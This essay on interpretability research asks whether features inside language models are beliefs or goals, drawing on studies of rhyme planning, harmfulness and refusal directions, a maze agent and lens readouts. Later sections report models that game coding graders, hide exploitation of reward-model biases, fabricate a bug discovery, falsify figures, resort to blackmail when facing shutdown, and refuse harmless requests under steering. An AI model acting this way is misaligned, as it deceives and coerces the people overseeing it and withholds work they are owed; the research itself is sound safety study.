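Telling a belief from an order requires changing the person's aim as well as the circumstances. A hungry person who believes there is food in the kitchen will get there by whichever door is open, so as long as the hunger lasts, the belief looks like an order to go to the kitchen. But someone on a diet may use the same belief to stay away.

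An intention that loses out to a stronger aim merely fails to produce its outcome, whereas a belief can help bring about the opposite outcome. The "France" vector that Gurnee and colleagues studied behaved like a belief, because removing it made the model more likely to name France when instructed not to.

A state that passes the test for being imperative can also be indicative. In Millikan's example, a hen's food call would pass, assuming that her chicks can reach her by different routes, and it also indicates that food is present.

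### A fixed-outcome test for features

The contrast suggests a procedure for testing a feature in a language model:

1. Use an output-centric description to name a possible outcome in advance, such as "the sentence ends in 'war'".
2. Set the feature to a value that it reaches on ordinary text, at one position only, and let the model continue without further steering.
3. Add obstacles. For example, force the next few words so that the easiest route to the outcome is no longer available.
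4. Change the task, including to one that requires the model to avoid the outcome.
5. Replace the feature with a related one and check that the outcome changes to match. This tests whether the contribution is specific.

Throughout, the researcher records whether the feature consistently produces the same outcome or only the same token. If the business feature makes the model write "war" immediately, even where the word makes no sense, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged, it behaves like a motoneuron. If the model reaches "war" through different wording when something blocks the usual phrase, the feature behaves more like the premotor state.

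The restriction to one position matters because a mere trigger can look flexible under continuous steering. Suppose a feature only adds 5 to the score of "war" at every position, which multiplies the word's odds by $e^5 \approx 148$. A probability of one in a million rises to only about 0.00015, so the model will almost certainly write something else. But once the preceding words have made "war" a reasonable continuation, with a probability of 0.05, the feature raises that probability to 0.89. The text would be fluent and would lead up to "war" differently each time, even though the feature only promotes one word.

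A high output score doesn't show that a feature is an instruction rather than a trigger, because the score is measured on one prompt, at one position, without changing the task. A feature that always promotes "war" in the same way could score highly, and the score can't distinguish it from a feature that would also lead the model to build a sentence around "war".

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence of a feature working towards a later outcome comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, expecting it to write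 word by word and find a rhyme only at the end.

An attribution graph showed that features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These word features then helped activate "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

Their input-centric labels would not show this role. A similar feature from another poem is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. Someone labelling it from its top-activating text would call it a detector for the word.

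Lindsey and colleagues then intervened at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model usually ended the line in "habit". When they injected "green", it ended the line in "green", which doesn't rhyme with the first line. They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" while injecting "green" at each position in turn, and this had an effect only at the line break.

The words in between changed as well. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before phrases such as "like a" that introduce a comparison with an animal. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When the first line was about the silver moon, the model's original second line ended in "peaceful night". Injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" produced a line about the path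 of "a lone white rabbit".

In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. This is fairly close to what Ward requires. The feature's contribution is specific, since a different feature leads to a different ending. The model also reaches the same ending through different words depending on the poem.

However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Three of the four sample lines they published for "rabbit" introduce the animal with "like", so some of the flexibility may come from a stock phrase that suits most poems. One of these lines, listed as a success, ends in "a timid hare". If the outcome is the word "rabbit", this is a failure, but if it is an animal of that sort, the feature produced it with a different token. A single line can't show which description is right, but because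 the result depends on that choice, a researcher should name the outcome before running the test.

A harder test would be to inject "rabbit" at the line break and then force the model to begin the line with "His hunger was a powerful". If the injected state holds the outcome fixed, the model should still get from that opening to "rabbit".

### Other models

Similar steering in other models sometimes changes the whole line and sometimes only one word.

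Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They added a steering vector at a single token near the end of the first line. The vector was the difference between the average activations on first lines with one rhyme and on first lines with another, not a feature from an SAE or a similar tool. Adding it changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words such as "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

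They also tested whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its ending. They took second lines that the models had written without steering, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model supply a new final word. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words made that rhyme more likely even without the first line.

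*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) includes this preparation in its definition of planning. An internal state must cause the model to write a particular later word or concept, and also to write a context that allows for that word or concept. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". A state for "Austin" may already be active on "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin" later, but the model would have written "is" anyway, so the state probably fails the second condition.

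Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses the articles "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this reliably, and the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had got it wrong. The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held the model's other features fixed, so these features don't simply promote "an" directly.

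However, when Hanna and Ameisen steered with the same features, the models often wrote the planned word but seldom the matching article, which looks more like a trigger. Ward's criterion is also stricter than their definition, because it concerns what would happen if circumstances changed. One could test this by forcing the model to write "a" and checking whether it reaches "accountant" by a detour, such as "a certified accountant", or simply writes "a accountant". On couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom prepare for it.

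*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) gives the clearest example of a mere trigger. Jacopin tried the Anthropic intervention on four small open models, using features whose vectors promote particular rhyme words. Injecting such a feature just before the place for the rhyme, while steering against the original rhyme, raised the probability of its word from almost nothing to 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. Judged by their effect on the next word, these are powerful output features.

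Jacopin then applied the same intervention at the line break and let the model write the whole line. In Gemma, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme didn't change. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the injected word and keeps the poem's original rhyme. Across four combinations of model and feature set, the injected word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them. These features make the model say a word immediately rather than work towards saying it later.

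This doesn't prove that the small models have no plans. Jacopin picked features by which outputs they promote, so the method favours features that act immediately, and none of them was naturally active at the position where steering worked. To avoid this problem, Jacopin also replaced Gemma's entire internal state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

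A state can also contain information about a future rhyme that the model doesn't use. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui distinguish positions where a probe can read the coming rhyme from positions where replacing the activation changes the rhyme. In all three model families they tested, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information there.

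These results seem to conflict with those of Maar and colleagues, but the position of the edit may explain part of the difference. Maar and colleagues steered at either the line break or the last word before it, whichever worked better. Jacopin replaced only the line break, so the model could still attend to the last word of the previous line when it produced the rhyme.

### The missing change of task

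All these poetry experiments give the model much the same task, so they don't test whether a vector's effect changes with the task. Adding one of the vectors used by Maar and colleagues at the last word of the first line might simply make the model act as if that line had ended in a different sound. The vector would then falsely describe the first line, and the aim of rhyming would come from the prompt. In that case, if the prompt asked for a second line that doesn't rhyme, the same vector should make the model avoid the new sound.

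That explanation doesn't work for the "green" injection, because "green" didn't rhyme with the first line. But the "rabbit" feature could still indicate that the word is an obvious rhyme for "grab it". A researcher could test this by telling the model not to end the line with the obvious rhyme and then strengthening the feature. Suppose 5% of lines end in "rabbit" before the feature is strengthened. If strengthening it reduced this to 1%, the model would be using the feature to identify the word to avoid. If the share rose to 40%, and the earlier words in the line still led up to "rabbit", the feature would be steering the model toward the same ending even though the task had changed.

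Even the second result would not rule out that the feature is a forecast. The fixed-outcome test can distinguish an order from a trigger or a report about the prompt, but it may not distinguish an order from a self-fulfilling forecast.

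## Harmfulness and refusal: a case where the two roles come apart

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests and help with the rest. A state that represents a request as harmful should therefore usually occur with one that leads to a refusal, and a researcher could easily mistake the two for one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell them apart by changing the model's task, which the rhyming experiments didn't do.

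### The single refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and found that a single direction seemed to control refusal. They compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, at the tokens that follow the instruction, and chose the direction with the best effect on refusal. When they added this direction, the models refused harmless requests. One steered model declined a request about yoga and claimed that yoga was dangerous.

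This procedure mixes the two kinds of description. The contrast between harmful and harmless instructions suggests the label "harmful", while choosing a direction by its effect suggests the label "refuse". Arditi and colleagues called it a refusal direction but cautioned that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) builds a direction from the same kind of contrast and calls it a harmfulness direction.

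### Reading the model at two positions

In a chat prompt, a few formatting tokens separate the user's instruction from the model's reply. Zhao and colleagues compared the residual stream at the last token of the instruction and at the last formatting token in Llama2-chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. Attention gives both positions access to the whole instruction.

Refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones can't show which property a position tracks, because they differ in both. The researchers therefore used these two groups only as reference points. They averaged the activations in each group and scored any other activation $h$ by which average it was closer to:

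$$s(h) = \cos(h,\, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h,\, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}).$$

The informative cases are the model's mistakes. For example, Llama3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy. On average, the mistakes fell on opposite sides at the two positions:

| Instruction | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
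| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

Activations therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the prompt, although in Llama2 the refusal pattern appears only in later layers. The choice of examples may explain part of this. The refused harmless questions come from XSTest, a set of innocent questions with alarming words, and so do some of the accepted ones. A refused question might group with the accepted ones at the end of the instruction partly because they share a style. But the question's style is the same at both positions, so style alone can't explain why the grouping changes a few tokens later.

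Averaging $s$ over all layers gives each instruction a harmfulness score at the first position and a refusal score at the second. In Llama2, across refused harmful and accepted harmless instructions, Zhao and colleagues call the correlation between the two scores relatively strong but give no coefficient. Even a high coefficient would prove little, because pooling two groups that differ on both scores is enough to produce one. The pattern doesn't hold for the instructions the model handled wrongly, since the harmless ones it refused had low harmfulness scores and many of the harmful ones it accepted had positive scores.

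The researchers call these scores the model's "beliefs". A score only shows which group an activation resembles, so finding out whether the model uses the difference between the groups requires an intervention.

### Two directions with the same label

For the intervention, Zhao and colleagues computed a direction at each position:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu^{\text{instruction}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{instruction}}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}} = \mu^{\text{prompt end}}_{\text{refused}} - \mu^{\text{prompt end}}_{\text{accepted}}.$$

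Both directions come mainly from comparing harmful instructions that the model refused with harmless ones that it accepted. They differ in where the researchers read the activations.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless instructions can produce refusals. In Llama3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals on 94% of these instructions at the best layer, and the refusal direction on 100%. Someone who labelled the directions from the steered text would label both "refuses requests". Ordinary top-activating text might not distinguish them either, since the model refuses most of the requests it represents as harmful.

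There were some signs that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ. In Llama2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. The cosine between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama2, an angle of about 84 degrees. The activations of refused instructions, by contrast, had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) similarly finds that, in a multilingual model, the change accompanying refusal is nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer.

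Angles are weak evidence, though, because good detectors of the same thing can also be nearly at right angles. The angle also depends on the token positions at which the directions are built. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction and a refusal direction from later in the prompt in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. When both directions were built at the instruction token, from overlapping contrasts, the cosine was 0.977 after standardising the activations.

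### The reply inversion task

To separate the two directions by their effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question after each instruction about whether the prompt could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

Normally, a harmful instruction calls for a refusal and a harmless one for agreement. In this task, a harmful instruction calls for "Certainly", a word that often begins an agreement, and a harmless one calls for "No". The two interpretations of a direction therefore make different predictions for a harmless instruction:

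| What the added direction does | Ordinary request | Question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Represents the request as harmful | The model refuses | "No" changes to "Certainly" |
| Promotes refusal | The model refuses | The answer stays "No" |

The results in Qwen2 matched these predictions. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions, such as one asking how to "kill the lights" in a room, made the model start to answer "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction instead generally left the answer at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. The pattern also held for questions about wrongdoing and ethical standards, and for Llama3 with a different wording.

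One experiment measured how specific the harmfulness direction is. For harmful instructions about hate, harassment and violence, the researchers subtracted harmfulness directions built from various categories of harm. At the best layer, the direction from the same category made Qwen2 answer "No" in 100% of cases, as did the direction for adult content. The average direction over all categories did so in 52% of cases, and the direction for political campaigning in 32%. "Harmful" is therefore too broad a label for any one of these directions, at least in this model. Refusal directions varied less across categories. The average cosine between the hate direction and the directions for other categories was 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.89 for refusal.

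The main comparison is weakened because its two conditions differ in where the direction was added as well as in which direction was used. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to the whole prompt because adding it to the instruction tokens alone had almost no effect. As a partial check, they built harmful-minus-harmless directions at several positions and added each one before the question. The direction from the end of the instruction had the strongest effect in both Qwen2 and Llama3.

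Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless instructions tended to produce "Certainly", so the unchanged "No" can't be explained by the direction having no effect on the answer.

A later replication supports the result in Qwen models but not in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding the harm direction changed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But the Llama result failed a stricter test that used steering vectors of matched size and random directions for comparison, where the harm direction changed none of the replies and pushed them towards "safe".

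### A report of harm and an order to refuse

In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction behaves like an indicative state, one that represents a request as harmful. Adding it can make the model refuse an ordinary request but answer "Certainly" to a question about harm. We would expect both responses if the direction made the model treat the request as harmful, whereas an order to refuse should not make it more willing to say "Certainly".

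Exactly what the direction describes is less clear. The questions about harm, wrongdoing and ethical standards gave similar results, so "harmful", "wrong" and "unethical" all fit. The direction might even represent that a request resembles requests people find objectionable.

A model can report harm without refusing. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) describes a "recognition axis" that made a model interpret ambiguous text as toxic without increasing refusals, even at very high strengths. This need not contradict the 94% refusal rate in Llama3, because the ambiguous inputs did not ask for anything forbidden. A model could recognise unpleasant content in them without having a reason to refuse. The axis may also represent toxic meaning rather than a harmful request.

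The causes of refusal may also differ between models. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests and swapped only the part of their activations that carries moral content. In OLMo-3-7B, this reproduced 24% of a full swap's effect on refusal and 66% of its effect on moral judgment. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 85% and 79%. Refusal therefore seems to draw on moral content more broadly in Llama than in OLMo. The evidence for a gap between refusal and moral judgment in OLMo is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the confidence interval for a related measure of the difference included zero.

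The refusal direction is a better candidate for imperative content, partly because of when it forms. In OLMo-3, the finished model's refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the direction that the same contrast gives in the pretrained model. Post-training therefore seems to have largely created it, possibly because of its effect on replies. But post-training includes imitation of existing replies as well as reinforcement learning. Imitation uses fixed text, as pretraining does, so the direction's late appearance doesn't show that rewards for refusing shaped it.

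### Refusing, or only writing "I cannot"

A direction that promotes refusal could represent the outcome of not complying, or it could just trigger an opening phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". Once a model has written that phrase, next-word prediction is enough to complete the refusal. In their ordinary steering tests, Zhao and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of a list of common refusal phrases, and a direction that just triggers an opening phrase could easily produce one of these.

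The reply inversion task gives some evidence for the narrower interpretation. A model that answers "No" to the question about harm has done what the user asked. If the refusal direction represented refusing, it might make the model decline to answer, and subtracting it should, if anything, make the model more cooperative. For a harmless instruction, the cooperative answer is still "No", but subtracting the direction tended to produce "Certainly", which is wrong. The direction seems to favour words of refusal over words of agreement, even where those words don't express refusal or agreement. But the question offered only two answers, which left the model little room to refuse in some other way.

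Several later experiments support the view that refusal directions help cause refusal, but they don't settle what those directions represent. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports adding each of eight models' own refusal direction at two positions while the model processed the prompt, but not while it replied. This raised the measure of refusal by 0.04 to 0.39, compared with at most 0.02 for random directions. The refusals therefore didn't depend on steering during the reply, but a direction that only triggered the first few words of the reply would have the same effect.

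Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built eleven directions from different kinds of refusal, such as declining harmful requests, unanswerable questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6. In Gemma-2-9B, steering with any of the eleven raised refusals from 50% to at least 92% on requests the model should refuse, and to at least 93% on harmless ones. Depending on the direction, the refusals cited harm, pointed out that the model isn't human, or expressed confusion.

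Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly affect how a model refuses, not whether it refuses. That conclusion is too strong for another of their models, Qwen-7B-Chat, where the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate at 50%.

Ward's criterion concerns a single state and requires an outcome that the model can reach in several ways. The different wordings here come from different directions, so their variety doesn't show that any one direction meets the criterion.

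A refusal direction may also influence the reason the model gives for refusing. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes an experiment on prompts about the model itself, which Gemma-2-9B already refused. When a direction for harmful-content refusals was added, the model still refused, but in the language of a harmful-content refusal.

In the yoga example from Arditi and colleagues, the steered model's refusal cited danger as the reason. The model might have represented yoga as dangerous, or it might only have reproduced the usual wording of a refusal. Asking the model under the same steering whether yoga could cause harm would help to distinguish these possibilities. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the steering wouldn't change its answer, though that may not hold for every model and refusal direction.

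If refusal directions represent an outcome, that outcome may be narrower than not complying. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five directions together failed to capture refusal outside safety contexts in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that refusal in reasoning models also depends on the written chain of thought.

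A second inversion task would address the question more directly. The researcher could make a harmless request and tell the model to reply "Yes" to decline it or "No" to accept it, then add the refusal direction. If the direction represents declining, the answer should change to "Yes". If it only triggers the usual words of refusal, the answer should stay "No".

The researcher could also apply the fixed-outcome test by adding the direction at one position of a harmless request for help with Spanish, then forcing the reply to begin with neutral words such as "Spanish verbs". If the resulting state represents declining, the model should still stop short of helping, in words that fit that opening. If the state is only a trigger, the model should either insert "I cannot" where it makes no sense or carry on with the lesson.

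## Using both descriptions to look for goals

Zhao and colleagues could distinguish a representation that describes harm from one that directs the network to refuse because the two would lead to different answers in their task. Researchers who look for goals inside networks have seldom had such a task. They typically find a state that tracks something relevant to a possible goal and show that changing the state changes what the network does. But a state that only describes the network's situation could pass both tests.

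### The maze agent and the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals in a network that steers an agent through mazes. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese is somewhere else, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

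About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. The researchers looked through them and picked out 11 that are active where the cheese is. Based on this input-side evidence, "cheese here" would be a good input-centric label.

For output-side evidence, they replaced the activations of these 11 channels with activations from a different maze. They checked the agent's most likely move at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the move changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. They also set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a high value. The agent often went towards the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

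Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations and the edits as a way to choose which goal the agent pursues. However, this agent tends to approach cheese, so an edit that made the network register cheese in the wrong place would also send the agent there. Reading the channels as "the cheese is here" therefore predicts the same movements as reading them as "go here". The agent reaches the edited location by different routes in different mazes, but a false belief about where the cheese is can also produce this behavior if the agent still aims for cheese.

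Some details fit slightly better with the activations describing the cheese's location than with them directing the agent there. The agent sometimes ignores the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent mostly went to the top-right corner anyway. The later layers therefore seem to process the edit as they would process cheese in that position, which doesn't always keep the agent from going to the corner. This is weak evidence, because a stronger goal could also override an instruction to go to the edited location.

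The researchers also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with the cheese in the maze and without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese. In many mazes, the agent behaved as if the cheese were hidden, which suggests that the vector describes where the cheese is. But removing an instruction to go to the cheese would also leave the agent heading for the corner, so the behaviour again fits both readings.

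The cheese vector is probably not a general appetite for cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas an appetite should apply wherever the cheese is.

A researcher could test whether the cheese channels represent "the cheese is here" or "go here" by training an agent in mazes where the colour of the border shows whether the cheese brings a reward or a penalty, then editing the channels under each colour. If the edit attracts the agent when cheese is good and repels it when cheese is bad, the channels represent a location. If it attracts the agent under both colours, they direct the agent there.

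The results of this experiment would apply to the new agent, but not necessarily to the original one. An agent that sometimes has to avoid cheese needs a neutral record of where the cheese is. The original agent never had to avoid cheese, so its channels may be more like the hen's food call, which both describes and directs. Or the channels may encode only the cheese's location, and the tendency to approach it may be built into the weights of later layers. In that case the agent would have something like a goal, but a catalogue of the network's activations would contain no feature for that goal.

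The channels also carry information besides the cheese's location. Replacing their activations with those from a second maze changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% over all squares in 30 mazes when the cheese could be anywhere in the second maze. The average change was still 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, so most of the effect didn't depend on where the cheese was.

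### Predicting what a model will do

A language model that writes out its reasoning may take many sentences to reach an answer. If it has an intention before the answer appears, some internal state should indicate what it will do. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, distinguish detection features, which respond to a behaviour already present in the text, from prediction features, which indicate that the behaviour is likely to follow.

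The researchers studied six behaviours in four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Three involved multiple-choice questions about preferring immediate rewards, seeking wealth or avoiding shutdown. The others were complying with harmful requests, following instructions hidden in a document, and siding with a user who was in the wrong. Depending on the model and behaviour, 23% to 88% of prompts led to different outcomes across ten sampled replies.

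To measure how likely a behaviour was at each stage, they cut a reply off after every sentence and had the model finish it many times from each point. If 7 of 10 continuations showed the behaviour, they labelled that point 0.7. Small differences in wording could change the probability. In one example, the probability of complying with a harmful request was 70% after an opening that began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% after one that began "Alright, so I need to".

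The researchers then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the residual stream at the end of each sentence. On new prompts, the probes correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases, with accuracy above 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. Their probability estimates were typically off by 0.2 to 0.3 on the multiple-choice questions and by 0.1 to 0.2 on the other tasks.

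For comparison, they trained identical probes only on activations from the final answers, where the behaviour had already happened. These detection probes were significantly worse at predicting the outcome from the reasoning. The gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning and nearly disappeared in the answers.

Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent past and future behaviour differently. That may be right, but the detection probes also had to work on a kind of text they had never seen in training, which could have shifted their outputs. Suppose a detection probe outputs 0.2 where the true probability is 0.3, and 0.4 where it is 0.8. It ranks the two points correctly, but both outputs are below 0.5, so it classifies only the first correctly. Testing how well the probes rank points in the reasoning would show how much of the gap comes from such shifts.

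The paper also describes prediction features as capturing what the model intends to do. Its evidence is that these features predict what follows, which doesn't show that they cause it. Any state that correlates with the outcome can help a probe predict it, including a state that represents the request. For example, Qwen2's harmfulness direction should predict refusal well, although it behaves like a report. A probe could also use what the model has already written. If the reasoning contains "I shouldn't help with this", a reader could predict a refusal from the text alone.

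Even a state that represented the model's own future behaviour might be a forecast rather than an intention. Someone trying to give up smoking may think there is a 70% chance that they will smoke at a party, without intending to. The probability labels fit a forecast better in one respect, because when slightly different openings lead to compliance 70% and 40% of the time, the model may not have decided yet, and there would be no intention for the probe to find.

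The paper's steering method doesn't settle the question. At each step, the model writes ten candidate sentences, and the method keeps the one with the highest or lowest probability of the behaviour, as predicted by a probe. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, steering in one direction raised the rate of choosing immediate rewards from 46.2% to 88.9%, and steering in the other lowered it to 5.1%. But the method changes the text without changing the feature. A person could steer the model in the same way by guessing where each candidate was leading, even though those guesses would not be the model's intentions.

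The usual way to steer does change the activations, by adding a vector built from the final answers. In the same model, this worked about as well as choosing sentences when the researchers limited the vector's strength to avoid too many unusable replies. In QwQ-32B, it usually had a stronger effect. A direction can therefore be effective at producing a behaviour even if it predicts that behaviour poorly.

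The fixed-outcome test would be more direct. If editing the predictive direction at the end of one sentence changed nothing, the direction would only reflect where the reasoning was heading. If the edit led the model to the new behaviour, and the model still reached it after the researcher inserted an argument against it, the edited state would look more like an intention, though it could still be a forecast.

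### "Secretly" and "reward"

The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave.

One of these models cheats on coding tasks by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. It was trained on synthetic documents that describe such tricks, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, then for safety. The researchers gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to the model after each stage and to a baseline without this training. One prompt asked for a function to check credit card numbers. They made the reply begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. For the baseline, the lens showed words including "code" and "request". For the versions after each training stage, it showed words including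 "fake", "secretly", "trick" and "fraud", although nothing in the request suggested deception.

Because of its training, the other model believes that the reward models that score its replies have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It exploits these biases and conceals this from the user. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens at the start of its replies, even when the user only asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in the lens for the baseline model, or in the logit lens for the misbehaving model.

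In both cases, the input-side evidence is that the words appear on ordinary prompts and only in the models with the special training. The output-side evidence is the lens readout. Together they show that the training left a trace that might not appear in the model's text, which makes the lens useful for screening. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, makes the stronger claim that the coding model's "malicious goal was evident".

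A word such as "secretly" could reflect an aim, a belief about the situation, or a topic that training has made prominent. The coding model's history gives some support to the last two. The deception words were already common after it had learned from the documents, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. A model that has seen many documents about cheating on code may simply associate code with cheating. Reinforcement learning then made the words more common, and safety training made them less so. These changes might reflect an aim, or an association that grew stronger as the model cheated more often.

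The other model's supposed aim is to get high scores, and the bias is a fact about the reward models that the model can exploit. "Bias" is therefore an odd name for its aim. "Reward" could refer to either the aim or the model's belief about the reward models.

A readout by itself is weak evidence of a goal, as the word "fake" illustrates. It appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that someone had fabricated to manipulate it, and there the word presumably described the results. It also appeared when Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. In that case the word might have named the plan, but it stayed in the readout while the model wavered between going through with the fabrication and making another honest attempt. An intention should have weakened when the model leaned toward honesty, so the word might instead have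 reflected the topic, which could stay the same throughout.

In a different experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the same executive plans to shut it down. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the directions for words indicating that the scenario was artificial, the share of replies in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

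Here, "fake" seems to express a belief about the situation. Without it, the model treated the shutdown as real and in a few cases resorted to blackmail, though most of the time it still refused on ethical grounds. The experiment is evidence that the words about artificiality affected the model's behavior, but not that "leverage" or "threat" did, though those words would more naturally express a plan.

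They also tested whether words related to ethics influence behaviour. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on its principles whenever someone interrupted it to ask, then tested it without interruptions. When it had to report on a bug that the agent in the transcript had invented, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in the lens. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25.

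On a second set of tasks, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05 and removing the words raised it only to 0.23, so other changes also contributed. These results show that words in the lens can influence what a model does, but not that "ethical" names an aim. A model that already tended to act ethically could also change its behaviour because it recognised that something was an ethical matter.

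For the coding model, one could remove "secretly" and "trick" and count how often it still cheats. If the rate stayed the same, the words would probably be no more than a topic. If it fell, they might still express either an aim or a belief. The chocolate model allows a sharper test, because one can reverse the means of reaching its supposed aim. Suppose the prompt says that the reward model now penalises chocolate, and the researcher strengthens the direction for "reward":

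| What the direction carries | Expected change in a recipe |
|---|---|
| The aim of getting a high score | Less chocolate |
| The belief that reward models like chocolate | More chocolate |
| The topic of rewards | No consistent change |

The test works only if the model treats the prompt's description of the reward model as true. A direction that just triggers the learned habit would also add chocolate, so the second outcome would have two possible explanations.

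Gurnee and colleagues describe six audit scenarios for Anthropic's production models, but they used removal in only one, the blackmail scenario. The examples from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 pair a readout with a transcript of what the model did. In one, "manipulation" appeared in the readout while the model was typing falsified performance figures. The word describes the act accurately, but a model could represent that it was manipulating figures without having manipulation as its goal.

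### The persona feature

OpenAI researchers have stronger evidence for a feature that controls misbehaviour. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad examples in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. A version trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features to find out what fine-tuning had changed. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and selected about 1,000 with large increases. They then steered GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that most increased misbehaviour while leaving at least 90% of replies coherent.

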